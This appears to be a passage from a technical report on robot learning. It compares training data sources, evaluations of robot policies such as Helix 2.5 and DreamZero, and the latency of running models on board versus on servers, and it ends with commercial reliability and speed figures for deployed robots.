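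Goldberg's stronger objection is about quality, because computer vision cannot yet recover precise finger movements from ordinary video. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. NVIDIA partly avoids this problem by tracking the hands during recording. O'Shei notes that the recordings still contain no data on joint torques (the turning forces at each joint), touch, or the limits of any particular robot's wrist or gripper.

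| Data | Years of non-stop recording | What it lacks for training a robot |
|---|---|---|
| Largest teleoperated dataset in Goldberg's estimate | about 1 | Volume |
| *RDT2*'s hand-held recordings | 1.1 | A robot's own joint movements |
| Human-1M, public part | 11 | Forces, and motions that fit a robot's hands |
| Ambi's parcel-sorting robots | 22 | Variety of tasks |
| Human-1M, whole collection | 114 | The same as the public part |
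| YouTube | 35,000 | Accurate three-dimensional motion, and forces |
| Text and images behind a large vision-language model | 100,000 | Motor commands |

Simulation could in principle supply any missing training data, and for walking it largely has. Figure trained the balance controller in *Introducing Helix 02* entirely in simulation, on more than 1,000 hours of human motion. Goldberg considers simulation unreliable for manipulation, where contact is much harder to model.

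Goldberg's own remedy is to put robots to work before they are general. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, combines learned components with conventional engineering to sort parcels, and human operators help when a robot drops one, which happens a few times an hour. Its robots have recorded 22 years of data in four years, but the data covers more than 100 million parcels, at about seven seconds each, and the job is much the same each time. Goldberg expects companies to expand from such jobs into neighbouring ones, as Ambi did from sorting parcels to stacking them. A company with a profitable first product can fund this expansion, but it is a slow way to reach tasks like making beds.

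### Pretrained models against specialists

Collecting broad data is only worthwhile if a policy trained on many tasks learns a new one better than a policy trained on that task alone. The Toyota Research Institute tested this in 1,800 real and about 47,000 simulated trials (*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, 2025). Its "large behavior model" is a diffusion policy trained on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, from more than 500 of the institute's own tasks and from public datasets. The researchers fine-tuned it on each test task and compared it with a single-task policy trained from scratch on that task's demonstrations.

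The tests were unusually careful. The evaluators did not know which policy they were running, and they tried every policy from one starting layout, in random order, before moving to the next layout. Each policy had 50 real trials per task in each condition. Other staff rechecked about a quarter of the real trials and disagreed with the original verdict on success in 2.3 percent of those.

On 16 simulated tasks from the pretraining data, the fine-tuned model clearly beat the specialist on three under ordinary conditions and on ten when the researchers changed the conditions. Pretraining therefore seems to help most when something differs from the demonstrations, as is usual in a home.

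The new tasks were long and difficult, such as coring and slicing an apple or fitting a bicycle rotor. The specialist model never finished setting a breakfast table with a real robot, and the fine-tuned model did better with 15 percent of the demonstrations than the specialist did with all of them. In simulation, the fine-tuned model matched the specialists with less than 30 percent of the data.

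Without fine-tuning, the pretrained model was no better than the specialists and sometimes worse, though the researchers found after the tests that a mistake in preparing its data may have reduced its performance. Fine-tuning could also worsen performance. In one simulated task, turning a cup upside down, the fine-tuned robot never moved from its starting pose in 89 of 200 trials.

The researchers made the tasks hard enough that policies would succeed about half the time, so that differences between policies would be visible. The success rates therefore don't show how reliable the robots would be at work.

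The study also gives some of the better evidence on how performance changes as the amount of data grows. The researchers pretrained four versions: on a quarter, half and all of their own tasks, and on all of them plus public data from other robots. When each version then received 15 percent of the demonstrations for a new task, performance rose with each increase in pretraining data by more than chance would explain. The extra pretraining mattered less when demonstrations of the new task were plentiful. These results come from five simulated tasks and measure partial progress, because complete successes were too rare to compare.

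### Which extra data helps

Robot recordings are expensive, so developers also train on cheaper data, a practice called co-training. *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies*, a 2026 conference paper by Lin, Arora and colleagues from the same institute, compared the options directly, using 89 trained policies, 58,000 simulated trials and 2,835 real ones. The baseline was a VLA that started from a pretrained vision-language model and then trained only on 523 hours of data from the target robot.

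| Added material | Effect on changed scenes, new tasks and following instructions |
|---|---|
| Ordinary images with text | Large improvement |
| Written descriptions of the robot's own recordings | Improvement, larger when a language model wrote them |
| Recordings from other kinds of robot | Improvement, mostly if used early in training |
| Human video with written descriptions | Improvement, especially with unfamiliar objects |
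| Human video turned into action codes | Helped only when robot data was scarce |
| The robot's own actions as compressed tokens | No reliable benefit, and sometimes harm |

None of the additions made a detectable difference on familiar tasks in familiar conditions. A benchmark that tests only those conditions, as the standard LIBERO test mostly does, would have shown none of the improvements.

The most useful additions all paired images with language. Lin and colleagues conclude that better general-purpose vision-language models should lead to better robots, which favours Binder's view that general AI will supply much of the missing control. But much of their real-robot evaluation used instructions such as "pick up the handle with soft bristles", which test language understanding at least as much as dexterity.

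Lin and colleagues found that training a model to predict compressed tokens made it perform worse on new tasks, yet Physical Intelligence trains the vision-language part of π0.7 this way. Adding other robots' recordings reduced the harm, so the technique may help only with much more robot data than Lin and colleagues had.

Combining the useful additions raised success on new simulated tasks to 72.6 percent, a 36.4 percent improvement over the baseline. These tasks required new skills with familiar objects in familiar surroundings. Lin and colleagues then fine-tuned the combined model on three long real tasks, such as packing a string bag, with 200 demonstrations each. The demonstrations averaged 93 seconds, so each task took about five hours of recording. The model completed 90.2 percent of the steps on average, while specialists often failed at precise moments such as fitting a cap on a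 bottle. A high step average does not show that a robot finishes its tasks, since one that always missed only the last of 13 steps would still complete 92 percent of them.

### Helix 2.5 in 30 unfamiliar homes

Figure ran a larger test of human video and counted only finished chores. On 17 September 2026 its chief executive, Adcock (2026), announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had its humanoids work there without new training. The robots ran Helix 2.5, a policy trained first on Index and then on recordings of the specific chores.

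The chores were putting 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, making a bed, and folding towels and putting them in a basket. According to 腾讯科技's account of Figure's write-up, *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, a trial succeeded only if the robot finished the whole chore without a safety intervention by a person. For each chore, Figure used one fixed version of the model in all the homes. An AI model and human reviewers checked that the toys, towels and bedding did not appear in the recordings of the chores.

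爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports that Helix 2.5 succeeded in 237 of 420 trials (56 percent) in a blind evaluation. A second policy with the same architecture, chore recordings and training settings, but no pretraining on Index, succeeded in 9 percent. The gap is too large to be due to chance, even though 14 trials in the same home are less informative than 14 trials in different homes.

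Figure calls the result "zero-shot", which usually means that a model does something it wasn't trained on. The homes and objects were new, but Figure had trained the robot on all three chores in other places. Helix 2.5 is therefore evidence that a robot can do a known chore in a new home, but it doesn't show that a robot can do one it was never taught. Working in new homes is probably the more valuable ability for a household-robot business, since most homes need the same few dozen chores and no company can record data in every home. The previous version, Helix 02, needed recordings from the place where it would work. Helix 2.5 matched Helix 02's success rate with half as many chore recordings.

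The 9 percent baseline started from random weights, whereas Helix 02, like nearly every VLA, started from a pretrained vision-language model. The experiment therefore compares Index with no pretraining, and a baseline that started from a vision-language model might have done much better.

This may explain why Figure found a large benefit from human video and Lin and colleagues found a modest one. Lin and colleagues' baseline was built on a vision-language model and had 523 hours of robot data, and adding action codes from human video helped only when robot data was scarce. They also had only 2,271 hours of human video, while Figure had far more video and a baseline with much more to learn. Both results are consistent with human video substituting for other kinds of experience, and so helping less when the policy already has more of them.

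Other evidence for human video is encouraging but indirect. Le Fil Robotique's *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) describes a WAM that pretrained on 50,000 hours of human video and no robot data. After training on robot demonstrations, it succeeded in 92 percent of trials in RoboTwin's uncluttered scenes, about the same as LingBot-VA, which had trained on 16,000 hours of robot recordings. The two may not have trained under identical conditions. In randomised scenes, the success rate of the model pretrained on human video fell to 69 percent. Figure had earlier reported in *Project Go-Big* that a robot learned to walk through cluttered rooms from human video alone. Navigation is easier to learn this way than gripping, because a person and a humanoid can take much the same path between a sofa and a table, while the right grip on a towel depends on the hand.

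Figure also says that success rose predictably with the amount of Index data, and calls this a scaling law for transfer from humans to humanoids. If that is right, the rate of improvement matters more than the 56 percent success rate. Suppose a household would accept a 5 percent failure rate, down from Helix 2.5's 44 percent. If every doubling of the data removed 30 percent of the remaining failures, Figure would need about 70 times as much data, which it can get by collecting more video. If every doubling removed only 10 percent, it would need about 1.6 million times as much, which is far more than it can collect.

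The robot would be slow even if it copied human motion perfectly. Helix 2.5 took more than five minutes to fold four towels in one demonstration, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). It did recover from a failed grasp of a toy by approaching it from a different angle. Policies that copy demonstrations have generally been poor at recovering from mistakes.

### DreamZero's claim to generalise twice as well

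In NVIDIA's DreamZero experiments, Ye and colleagues varied the type of model instead of the data. They trained DreamZero, their WAM, and two leading VLAs, GR00T N1.6 and π0.5, on the same 500 hours of recordings from AgiBot G1 robots, which have two arms and a mobile base. All the models had the same number of training steps and the same amount of data per step. One version of each VLA had the advantage of earlier training on thousands of hours of data from other robots, which DreamZero lacked.

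All tests used objects and places absent from the training data, with 80 trials for each group of ten tasks. On familiar kinds of task, such as wiping up a mess or folding a shirt, DreamZero earned 62.2 percent of the available progress points and the best VLA earned 27.4 percent. On tasks absent from the 500 hours of training data, including ironing and untying shoelaces, DreamZero earned 39.5 percent and the best VLA 16.3 percent. The claim of more than twice the generalisation is based on these results.

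The claim is about progress, and completed tasks are much rarer. On a different robot, the Franka arm, Ye and colleagues reported both measures for 20 unfamiliar tasks with two trials each. DreamZero made 49 percent progress, against 33 percent for π0.5 and 31 percent for GR00T N1.6, which is about one and a half times as much as either rival, rather than twice as much. It completed the task in nine of the 40 trials (22.5 percent), against three (7.5 percent) for π0.5 and five (12.5 percent) for GR00T N1.6. Its lead of four trials over GR00T N1.6 could easily be luck.

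DreamZero's advantage also shrank with fine-tuning. After training on 33 hours of recordings of shirt folding and 40 hours of table clearing, it and the pretrained VLAs did about equally well on those tasks. It stayed clearly ahead only in packing fruit, which had 12 hours of recordings. Toyota's researchers likewise found that pretraining mattered less once there was plenty of data on the task itself.

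Two of the smaller experiments matter more for the data gap. Adding 12 minutes of video of people, or 20 minutes of video from another kind of robot, without any record of motor commands, improved DreamZero's performance on unfamiliar tasks by more than 42 percent. After training on AgiBot recordings, DreamZero also adapted to a new two-armed robot with 30 minutes of unstructured practice data. If other laboratories can reproduce these results, a developer could switch robots without restarting data collection, and Goldberg's year of recordings would be more useful than it first appears.

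Ye and colleagues also found that varied recordings worked better than repeated demonstrations of fewer tasks for the same total hours. Their average recording lasted 4.4 minutes and contained about 42 small subtasks. This suggests that some of the data shortage comes from developers having operators repeat one motion hundreds of times.

### Harder chores, and the missing sense of touch

Physical Intelligence has tested its models on chores chosen to be awkward for robots, such as washing a greasy frying pan. In this "Robot Olympics", its robots succeeded about 52 percent of the time on average. This can't be compared with Helix 2.5's 56 percent, because the tasks, robots and rules were all different. The company's later π0.7 model folded a T-shirt on a robot it had no laundry recordings for, which is a harder kind of generalisation than doing a known chore in a new home.

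Many of these chores involve forces that cameras don't record, like the pressure needed to scrub a pan without pushing it off the counter. Teleoperated recordings and human video usually don't include touch either. Figure's robots have fingertip sensors that detect a force of about three grams, according to The Decoder's *figure ai shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty*. In the demonstration, a robot running Helix 02 unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in 61 consecutive actions over four minutes. The video can't show how much the sensors contributed. To find out, Figure would have to run the same policy with and without them, as it did with Index.

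Robots probably do not need touch for most of the tasks they currently fail. RoboDojo's expert operators completed every real task, although teleoperation rigs like theirs usually give little or no sense of contact. Touch is more likely to matter for speed, fragile objects, and jobs where the hand hides the point of contact.

### How selection can flatter a company's trials

Trials run by a developer are most trustworthy when they compare two of its own policies that differ in one respect. The robots, tasks and evaluators are then the same for both, and a blind evaluator can't favour either. Toyota's comparison with specialists and Figure's comparison of policies with and without Index are of this kind. A success rate that a developer reports without a comparison is much less informative, because the developer chose the tasks.

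A company may also have chosen its policy using the same results it reports. Suppose it trains ten versions of a policy that each succeed half the time, and tests each in 50 trials. The best of them will typically score about 61 percent by chance. If the company publishes that figure without testing the winner again, it overstates the policy's success rate by about 11 percentage points. The same bias arises less visibly when a company tries many training recipes and writes up the one that worked.

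Comparisons with baselines can also favour a developer's own model, since developers know it best and may tune a competitor's less well. This concern applies less to Ye and colleagues, because one of the VLAs that DreamZero beat was NVIDIA's own GR00T N1.6. But they chose ironing and untying shoelaces as tests, which suit a model whose advertised strength is new motions.

Outside tests give some idea of how robots perform when their developers don't choose the tasks. π0.5's developers built it to work in unfamiliar homes, but it scored at most 13 percent in every category of RoboColosseum's open trials, where operators invented the tasks. A company testing its own robot can choose only chores it has trained the robot to do.

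Helix 2.5 was not among the policies in that test, and outsiders could not recount its score from the evidence Figure has published. The company released about four hours of video. Its robots took roughly a minute and a half to tidy a room and more than five minutes to fold four towels. At an average of three minutes each, 420 trials would last 21 hours, so the video could show only about a fifth of them.

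## Measurements of control on on-board computers

Figure runs its Helix controllers on processors inside the robot, whereas developers who entered RoboDojo could control its arms over the internet from their own computers. A remote computer can be far more powerful, but the robot then depends on the connection. *VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives patchy wireless coverage and private camera images as reasons to compute close to the robot. Both apply in a care home, where a robot rides in lifts, works behind thick walls and films people in their bedrooms.

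A robot arm above a table can stop and wait if it loses its connection, but a walking humanoid falls over if its balance controller stops sending targets. That controller therefore has to run on board, which is easy because it can be a small network. It is harder to decide where to run the model that chooses how to grasp a mug, which has billions of parameters.

### Timing a slow model

A controller that runs at 50 steps a second needs a new action every 20 milliseconds. If a model takes 200 milliseconds to compute its output, the robot needs ten actions in that time. The model must therefore output a chunk of several actions at once, and the computer must start computing the next chunk at least ten steps before the current one runs out.

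Suppose each chunk has 50 steps and lasts one second. The computer takes new images after step 40 and computes the next chunk from them while the arm carries out steps 41 to 50. The new chunk also begins at step 41, so its first ten actions are out of date when it arrives, and the robot discards them. Each chunk therefore supplies 40 useful steps, and the computer takes new images every 0.8 seconds.

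If something slips just after the computer has taken its images, the robot starts to respond a second later. Computing continuously shortens this delay to 200–400 milliseconds. A dropped object falls about 20 centimetres in 200 milliseconds (½ × 9.8 × 0.2²) and 78 centimetres in 400, which is almost the height of a kitchen counter.

The robot could instead stand still while it computes. With these numbers it would be motionless for a sixth of the time, which is tolerable for folding towels. Longer chunks keep the arm moving but don't help it react sooner.

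Carr (2026), in *TWIRL #23*, suggests that a robot's control layers should ideally take 1 to 10 milliseconds for reflexes, 30 to 100 milliseconds for perception, and 1 to 10 seconds for deliberation. Figure claims roughly these speeds for Helix 02, but Carr thinks the fast layers barely exist in general-purpose robots today.

### On the robot or on a server

Delay is a weaker argument for on-board computing than it first appears. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026) calculates how long π0 takes to turn a camera image into an action chunk on various chips and networks. In the table, Jetson Thor is NVIDIA's computer for robots and the B100 is one of its data-centre chips. The last two columns convert each delay into control steps and the distance an object would fall in that time.

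| Where π0 runs | Delay | Steps at 50 a second | Fall of a dropped object |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the robot (Jetson Thor) | 53 ms | 3 | 1.4 cm |
| Nearby B100 server over Wi-Fi 7 | 8 ms | 1 | under 1 mm |
| Nearby B100 server over 5G | 28 ms | 2 | 4 mm |
| Nearby B100 server over 4G | 73 ms | 4 | 2.6 cm |
| Distant data centre over 4G | 273 ms | 14 | 37 cm |

A good server in the same building responds six times faster than the robot's own computer, Thor. Even a consumer graphics card reached over Wi-Fi responds faster than Thor.

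These are best-case figures because the calculation assumes software that uses each chip perfectly. When Jiang and colleagues checked their calculation against a carefully tuned π0 on a consumer card, π0 reached 73 to 83 percent of the calculated speed. The calculation also assumes fixed, typical network delays, but a real wireless link can stall for a second when a robot turns a corner. In the 50-step example, a robot whose request fails at step 40 has 200 milliseconds of actions left.

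Splitting one model between a server and the robot is typically slower than running all of it on the robot. If the server runs the large vision-language part and the robot runs the small action expert, the server has to send the vision-language part's internal signals to the robot, which takes 44 milliseconds over Wi-Fi 7 and 258 over 5G. A separate planner sends only a line of text or one picture, so it is the natural part to run in a data centre.

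Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) introduces Dream-1, a WAM that customers can rent from $3 an hour to control their own two-armed robots over the internet. That is a tenth of the $30 hourly wage in Binder's payback calculation, but at 2,000 working hours a year it comes to $6,000, so five years of fees would equal the price of his $30,000 robot. An on-board chip avoids the fee but sits idle whenever the robot does, while many customers can share a data-centre chip.

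Some robots have no server close enough to control them. *End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* (2026) studies rovers on the Moon, where a radio signal from Earth takes about 1.3 seconds each way. Its VLA took 225 milliseconds on an RTX 5090, a desktop graphics card that draws up to 575 watts. The calculated minimum was 108 milliseconds for that card and 340 milliseconds for Thor, which draws up to 130 watts. Thor's minimum is about three times as long even though Thor can do slightly more arithmetic per second than the desktop card in the number format the model uses.

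### Memory speed

The reason is memory bandwidth, the rate at which a processor can read from its memory. The processor has to read a network's parameters from memory on every pass. Thor reads 273 gigabytes a second, the RTX 5090 1,792, and the B100 8,000. Thor uses slower memory to save power. On a 2-kilowatt-hour battery, a 130-watt computer would use 6.5 percent of the charge every hour and a 575-watt card nearly 29 percent, and the robot would also have to get rid of the heat.

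π0's action expert has about 300 million parameters of two bytes each, or 0.6 gigabytes, which Thor can read in 2.2 milliseconds. Removing the noise from a chunk takes ten passes, and therefore at least 22 milliseconds. Jiang and colleagues also count the time to read the signals from the vision-language part, and calculate 26 milliseconds.

More processing power does little to speed up this stage. Carr finds that Thor has 2,070 times the arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's leading robot computer of 2015 but only 10.7 times the memory bandwidth.

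Memory capacity is less of a problem. π0 needs about 5 gigabytes and Thor has 128. The small VLA in *TurboVLA* (2026) needs less than one gigabyte and produces 32 chunks a second, though on a desktop card. The exception is a robot that stores many past moments. Jiang and colleagues calculate that storing 100 would slow π0 on Thor from 19 computations a second to 8, and storing 1,000 would slow it to 1.3. A recurrent or state-space network would avoid this progressive slowdown because it keeps a fixed-size summary of the past. The calculation covers only transformers, so it does not show how much speed a robot would gain by switching or how many tasks it would then fail.

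### What 18 models achieve

Xu and colleagues timed 18 open models, nearly all of them VLAs, on Thor and on a comparable AMD computer. They gave each model the same two camera images and instruction from LIBERO and ran it on its developers' software without optional speed-ups. One model can generate actions in two ways, so there were 19 set-ups.

The times on Thor ranged from 77 milliseconds for X-VLA to 6.3 seconds for VLA-0. LIBERO runs at 20 steps a second, so a model keeps pace if it takes less than 50 milliseconds per action in its chunk. Ten of the 19 set-ups met this limit on Thor and nine on the AMD machine. At 50 steps a second, the limit would be 20 milliseconds.

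A model can keep pace in this sense and still react slowly. π0.5 spends less time per action than VLA-Adapter because it outputs 50 actions at a time instead of eight, but each of its computations takes 4.4 times as long. Jiang and colleagues calculate that going from 50 to 250 actions per chunk adds only 11 percent to π0's computing time on a B100.

The number of parameters explains only 9 percent of the variation in times on Thor, and the number of passes through the network matters much more. VLA-0 writes its actions as ordinary decimal digits, which takes 208 tokens at about 30 milliseconds each, or about 6 seconds in total. GR00T N1.7 is nearly as large, but it uses a few flow-matching steps and finishes in 119 milliseconds. MolmoAct2 gives the cleanest comparison because it can generate actions either way with the same parameters, and it is 2.3 times slower when it generates them token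 by token. Two models that write out their reasoning before acting spend about 91 percent of their time on the reasoning.

Within a single design, larger models do run more slowly. Jiang and colleagues estimated that a version of π0 with 9 billion parameters would run 3.9 times a second on Thor, and one with 17 billion would run 2.1 times a second. A version with 81 billion would not fit in Thor's memory at the usual two bytes per parameter, but a B100 could run it almost ten times a second.

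Older robot computers can run smaller models. *LiteVLA-H* (2026) reports that its drone model, running on Thor's predecessor, the Jetson AGX Orin, takes 51 milliseconds to produce a single steering command and 150 to describe the scene in one sentence. The drone therefore steers first and describes the scene in the background.

### Faster software and its side effects

Better software can remove much of the time that models take to run on Thor. Xu and colleagues applied three improvements in turn to two of the models. They first compiled each model, which for π0.5 replaces about 13,000 separate launches of small programs on the graphics processor with 15. They then switched to software that merges neighbouring operations, and finally stored the parameters in 4 bits instead of 16, so that the processor has less to read. The middle figures in the table are calculated from the reported speed-ups.

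| Improvement, each added to the ones above | π0.5 on Thor | GR00T N1.7 on Thor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 318 ms | 119 ms |
| Compiling the model | about 127 ms | about 117 ms |
| Merging operations | about 71 ms | about 83 ms |
| Storing parameters in 4 bits | 44 ms | 46 ms |

In these tests π0.5 output actions in chunks of ten, and each chunk lasts 200 milliseconds at 50 steps a second. The unimproved model takes longer than that to compute a chunk, so the arm would have to wait. The improved model takes 44 milliseconds, so the computer can start on the next chunk three steps before the current one ends and still finish in time.

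The merged, 4-bit versions exist only for these two of the 18 models and only on NVIDIA's Thor computer, so a robot maker that wants them has little choice of supplier. The only improvement available on the AMD machine was compiling. After all the improvements, the two models ran 5.7 to 7.8 times faster on Thor than on the AMD machine, up from 2.0 to 2.5 times faster before.

Preparing the camera images and text for the network also takes time, and none of the improvements shortened this step. For GR00T N1.7, its share of the total time grew from 12 to 39 percent, or about 18 of the final 46 milliseconds. Published timings often leave this step out, including those in *TurboVLA* and *Accelerating VLA Inference with Perturbation Informed Execution* (2026), so a working robot will be slower than these timings indicate.

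Some of the speed-ups change what the robot does. Compiling π0.5 altered its actions and could flip a gripper command, which might open the hand when it should stay closed. Xu and colleagues compared the compressed models' actions with the originals using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of numbers point in the same direction. The similarity was at least 0.998 with 8-bit parameters and at least 0.93 with 4-bit ones. For two actions of equal size, 0.998 corresponds to a difference of about 6 percent of that size, and 0.93 to about 37 percent.

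A 37 percent difference could be harmless if the compressed model is following another good path to the mug. Determining this requires success rates, which Xu and colleagues did not measure. *ActionFlow* (2025), which overlaps the stages of OpenVLA's computation on the Jetson AGX Orin, reports no loss of success across LIBERO-style tasks. This is only partly reassuring, since LIBERO's tests start so close to the demonstrations that a slightly degraded policy could still pass.

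### World action models on robots

WAMs remain much slower than π0.5, mostly because they generate video. Fast-WAM and a similar model, GigaWorld-Policy, don't generate video when running on the robot. Their reported times are 190 and 360 milliseconds, compared with 73 for π0 on a consumer graphics card. Zhang and colleagues note that both do slightly worse on RoboTwin than LingBot-VA, the leading WAM there. Skipping the video therefore closes much of the speed gap, but performance drops slightly in familiar scenes and, if *iWAM*'s results hold up, more in unfamiliar ones.

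A large WAM like DreamZero would be hard to run on board. Its 14 billion parameters take up 28 gigabytes at two bytes each, which Thor needs about 100 milliseconds to read on each pass. A chunk lasts 1.6 seconds, so Thor could make at most 15 passes per chunk even if the arithmetic were instant. The robot company Telexistence has worked with DreamZero, according to Amazon Web Services' physical AI blog, but the robots it has deployed still use VLAs.

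Smaller WAMs are improving. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) presents an open 7-billion-parameter model with the highest success rate on NVIDIA's RoboLab benchmark. The model has less than half the parameters of the previous best open model and runs up to 3.95 times faster. At two bytes per parameter, one pass would still take at least 50 milliseconds on Thor.

### Overlapping and dividing the work

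Computing while the robot moves, as in the 50-step example, avoids pauses but does not shorten the delay. Jiang and colleagues calculate that, over 4G to a distant data centre, overlapping requests would raise the number of answers from 3.7 to about 50 a second, but each answer would still be based on images 273 milliseconds old. They warn that such old images may make the robot's actions worse.

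How much a delay hurts performance probably depends on whether anything in the scene moves by itself. Lazzati and colleagues' policies did well with observations several steps old, which suggests that a short delay matters little when the mug stays put. It probably matters more when the mug is rolling. Overlapping chunks can also make the arm jerk when it switches from the old chunk to the new one, if the two differ. A method called real-time chunking reduces this by generating the new chunk as a continuation of the actions the robot has already committed to.

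A two-level system can also save time on board. In Jiang and colleagues' calculation for Thor, π0's vision-language part takes 20.3 milliseconds and the rest takes 32.3. Running the vision-language part only five times a second uses about 102 milliseconds of each second and leaves 898 for the rest, enough for 27.8 new chunks a second instead of 19. However, the robot then acts on information about the scene that can be a fifth of a second old.

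### Does computing hold robots back now?

On-board computers seem fast enough for current VLAs, though they cause some inconvenience. On LIBERO, π0.5 did much better with ten actions at a time than with 50. Ten actions last half a second on that benchmark, and even the unimproved model needs only 318 milliseconds on Thor to compute its next actions. The larger π0.7 would take at least 61 milliseconds on Thor, based on the bandwidth calculation, and the robot carries out 300 to 500 milliseconds of each chunk of actions.

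RoboDojo's results support the same conclusion, because its entrants did not have to fit their policies into a robot's power budget, and even the best of them mostly failed. Policies also fail in simulators that pause while the policy computes. Faster chips would not have prevented these failures, though they would help with catching, walking over rough ground and other tasks where conditions change while the policy computes.

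Carr raises the opposite possibility, that slow growth in memory bandwidth is the main obstacle to general-purpose robots, because good enough models would soon follow once the hardware could run them. This fits the evidence better for the largest models. The general-purpose models that outperformed VLAs in RoboColosseum's open trials run in data centres, and GPT-6 Astra needed more than 30 seconds per decision in X Square Robot's simulation, which is enough time for more than 1,500 actions at 50 steps a second.

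Some large models could still run on board as planners. Compressed to 4 bits per parameter, the 81-billion-parameter version of π0 would take about 41 gigabytes and fit easily on Thor. Reading its parameters for one full computation, with ten passes of its action expert, would take about a third of a second. That is too slow to catch a mug but fast enough to decide which cupboard to open next.

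## Robots in commercial use, shipments and investment

A robot that does well in tests may still have no buyer. In *Where Autonomy Works*, written for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) assessed 14 tasks by how well the best available robot of any shape did each one. They considered only robots that sense, decide and act without human control, which excludes most industrial robots because those follow a script or an operator. They placed each task at one of five stages based on reliability, speed, cost and generalisation.

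| Stage | What it means | Tasks at this stage in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | Robots have done only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in the lab | Robots have the individual skills, but under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
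| Validated in the lab | Robots do most of the task fairly reliably in controlled settings | Sorting parcels; folding laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot | Real use in a limited area or for a limited purpose | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
| Production | Commercial use with proven economic value | Picking varied items; navigating underwater |

All three navigation tasks had reached at least the pilot stage, but only one of the eleven object-handling tasks had. Rivière and Denain say this is because navigation requires less precision. A robot can cross a room 10 centimetres off course without harm, but it can't be that far off when reaching for a glass. Wheeled robots have delivered food for Uber Eats in parts of Japan for nearly two years, and Caterpillar and Komatsu have deployed thousands of driverless trucks in remote mines.

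Guerrier and colleagues' office tests seem to conflict with this, since 17 of 40 runs ended in a collision. But their robots steered by camera alone after one guided trip, whereas most commercial robots work in mapped buildings or small delivery zones.

### What has changed since February

Epoch's cable task requires connecting three kinds of cable inside a desktop computer, with little space and poor visibility. No robot had attempted all of it. But the Chinese battery maker CATL was already using humanoids to plug connectors on flexible cables into battery packs, and claimed human speed and 99 percent reliability. In March 2026 the robot maker Galbot announced a successful test on CATL's lines, according to the market research firm Counterpoint Research (2026). Yet in RoboDojo's real-robot tests, none of the ten policies managed to plug in a charger. The difference is probably that a factory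 can prepare a robot for one connector that always arrives in about the same place, so Epoch's classification of the general task still holds.

Progress on small, precise movements has been faster, at least in developers' own tests. When Epoch wrote its assessment, Google DeepMind's robot, trained on 2,000 demonstrations, could lace a shoe in 70 percent of attempts at an easy version of the task. According to *Robots* (2026), a report by the investment firm Activant Capital, Generalist AI's GEN-1 model averaged a 99 percent success rate across several dexterous tasks in April, up from 64 percent for its predecessor. GEN-1 serviced robot vacuum cleaners more than 200 times in a row and folded 86 T-shirts in a row.

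An unbroken run of successes is less conclusive than it sounds. At 95 percent confidence, a run of 86 successes is compatible with a true success rate as low as 96.6 percent, and a run of 200 with one as low as 98.5 percent. Both figures assume that the company didn't pick its best run. Demonstrating a 99.9 percent success rate this way would take about 3,000 successes in a row.

There is the least to report on furniture assembly. The closest attempt was a robot in Berkeley that held planks in position while a person drove in the screws, and the last plank needed special handles. The task also requires using tools, handling unfamiliar parts and completing a long sequence of steps. The best policy in RoboDojo's simulation completed only 14.9 percent of long tasks, so a higher rating would be hard to justify.

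By February, DYNA Robotics' robots had folded more than 200,000 towels in three months for ten business customers, who accepted 99 percent of them. In a demonstration, one of the robots folded about 850 napkins in 24 hours, at roughly 60 percent of human speed. If towels take as long as napkins, the commercial work would take two or three robots running around the clock, or six or seven people working full-time. Household clothes, however, vary more than a commercial laundry's towels. Figure's Helix 2.5 has since attempted chores in unfamiliar homes, but succeeded only 56 percent of the time.

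Parcel sorting by humanoid robots may move from demonstrations to trials in 2027. Figure's humanoid sorted parcels in an hour-long uncut video with a claimed accuracy of 95 percent, which Rivière and Denain thought was good enough for a limited trial at a real site. The logistics company GXO plans to test a different humanoid on sorting and other jobs that year.

### Failures per hour

A warehouse robot that picks 500 items an hour with a 99 percent success rate fails five times an hour. The table shows how many robots one person could look after, assuming each failure takes two minutes to clear.

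| Success rate | Failures per hour at 500 picks | Minutes of help per hour | Most robots one person could cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 25 | 50 | 1 |
| 99% | 5 | 10 | 6 |
| 99.9% | 0.5 | 1 | 60 |
| 99.99% | 0.05 | 0.1 | 600 |

The real numbers would be lower, because failures sometimes coincide and the attendant has to walk between machines. A robot that is 99 percent reliable also loses at least a sixth of its working time if it stops while it waits for the attendant. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that warehouse picking is above 99 percent reliable, and possibly 99.9 percent. At 99.9 percent, keeping the robots going would take a tenth of the labour needed at 99 percent.

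The same failure rate matters much less in slow work. DYNA's robot folded 99.4 percent of its napkins successfully, so it got about five wrong in a day, and it carried on without help each time. At 500 picks an hour, the same success rate would mean three failures an hour, and a dropped item, unlike a badly folded napkin, can jam a conveyor. *The global humanoid robot index*, from the industry news site HumanoidMegaHub, reports that Audi and Agile Robots are piloting humanoids on a task done a million times a day. A success rate of 99.9 percent there would leave 1,000 failures a day for someone to fix.

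### How slow a robot can be

Rivière and Denain found that robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, but they don't consider this the main barrier, because a robot can work 20 hours a day. That is 2.5 times an eight-hour shift, so a robot matches one worker's daily output only if it takes at most 2.5 times as long per item. The table applies this limit to the speeds in their assessment, assuming that every robot works 20 hours a day.

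| Robot and job | Speed compared with a person | Output per day, in eight-hour workers |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's Vulcan, picking and stowing | About the same | 2.5 |
| DYNA-1, folding napkins | 60% | 1.5 |
| Figure's humanoid, sorting parcels | 4 times slower | 0.6 |
| Physical Intelligence and Figure, folding towels | 5 times slower | 0.5 |
| Physical Intelligence, folding jeans | At least 10 times slower | 0.25 or less |

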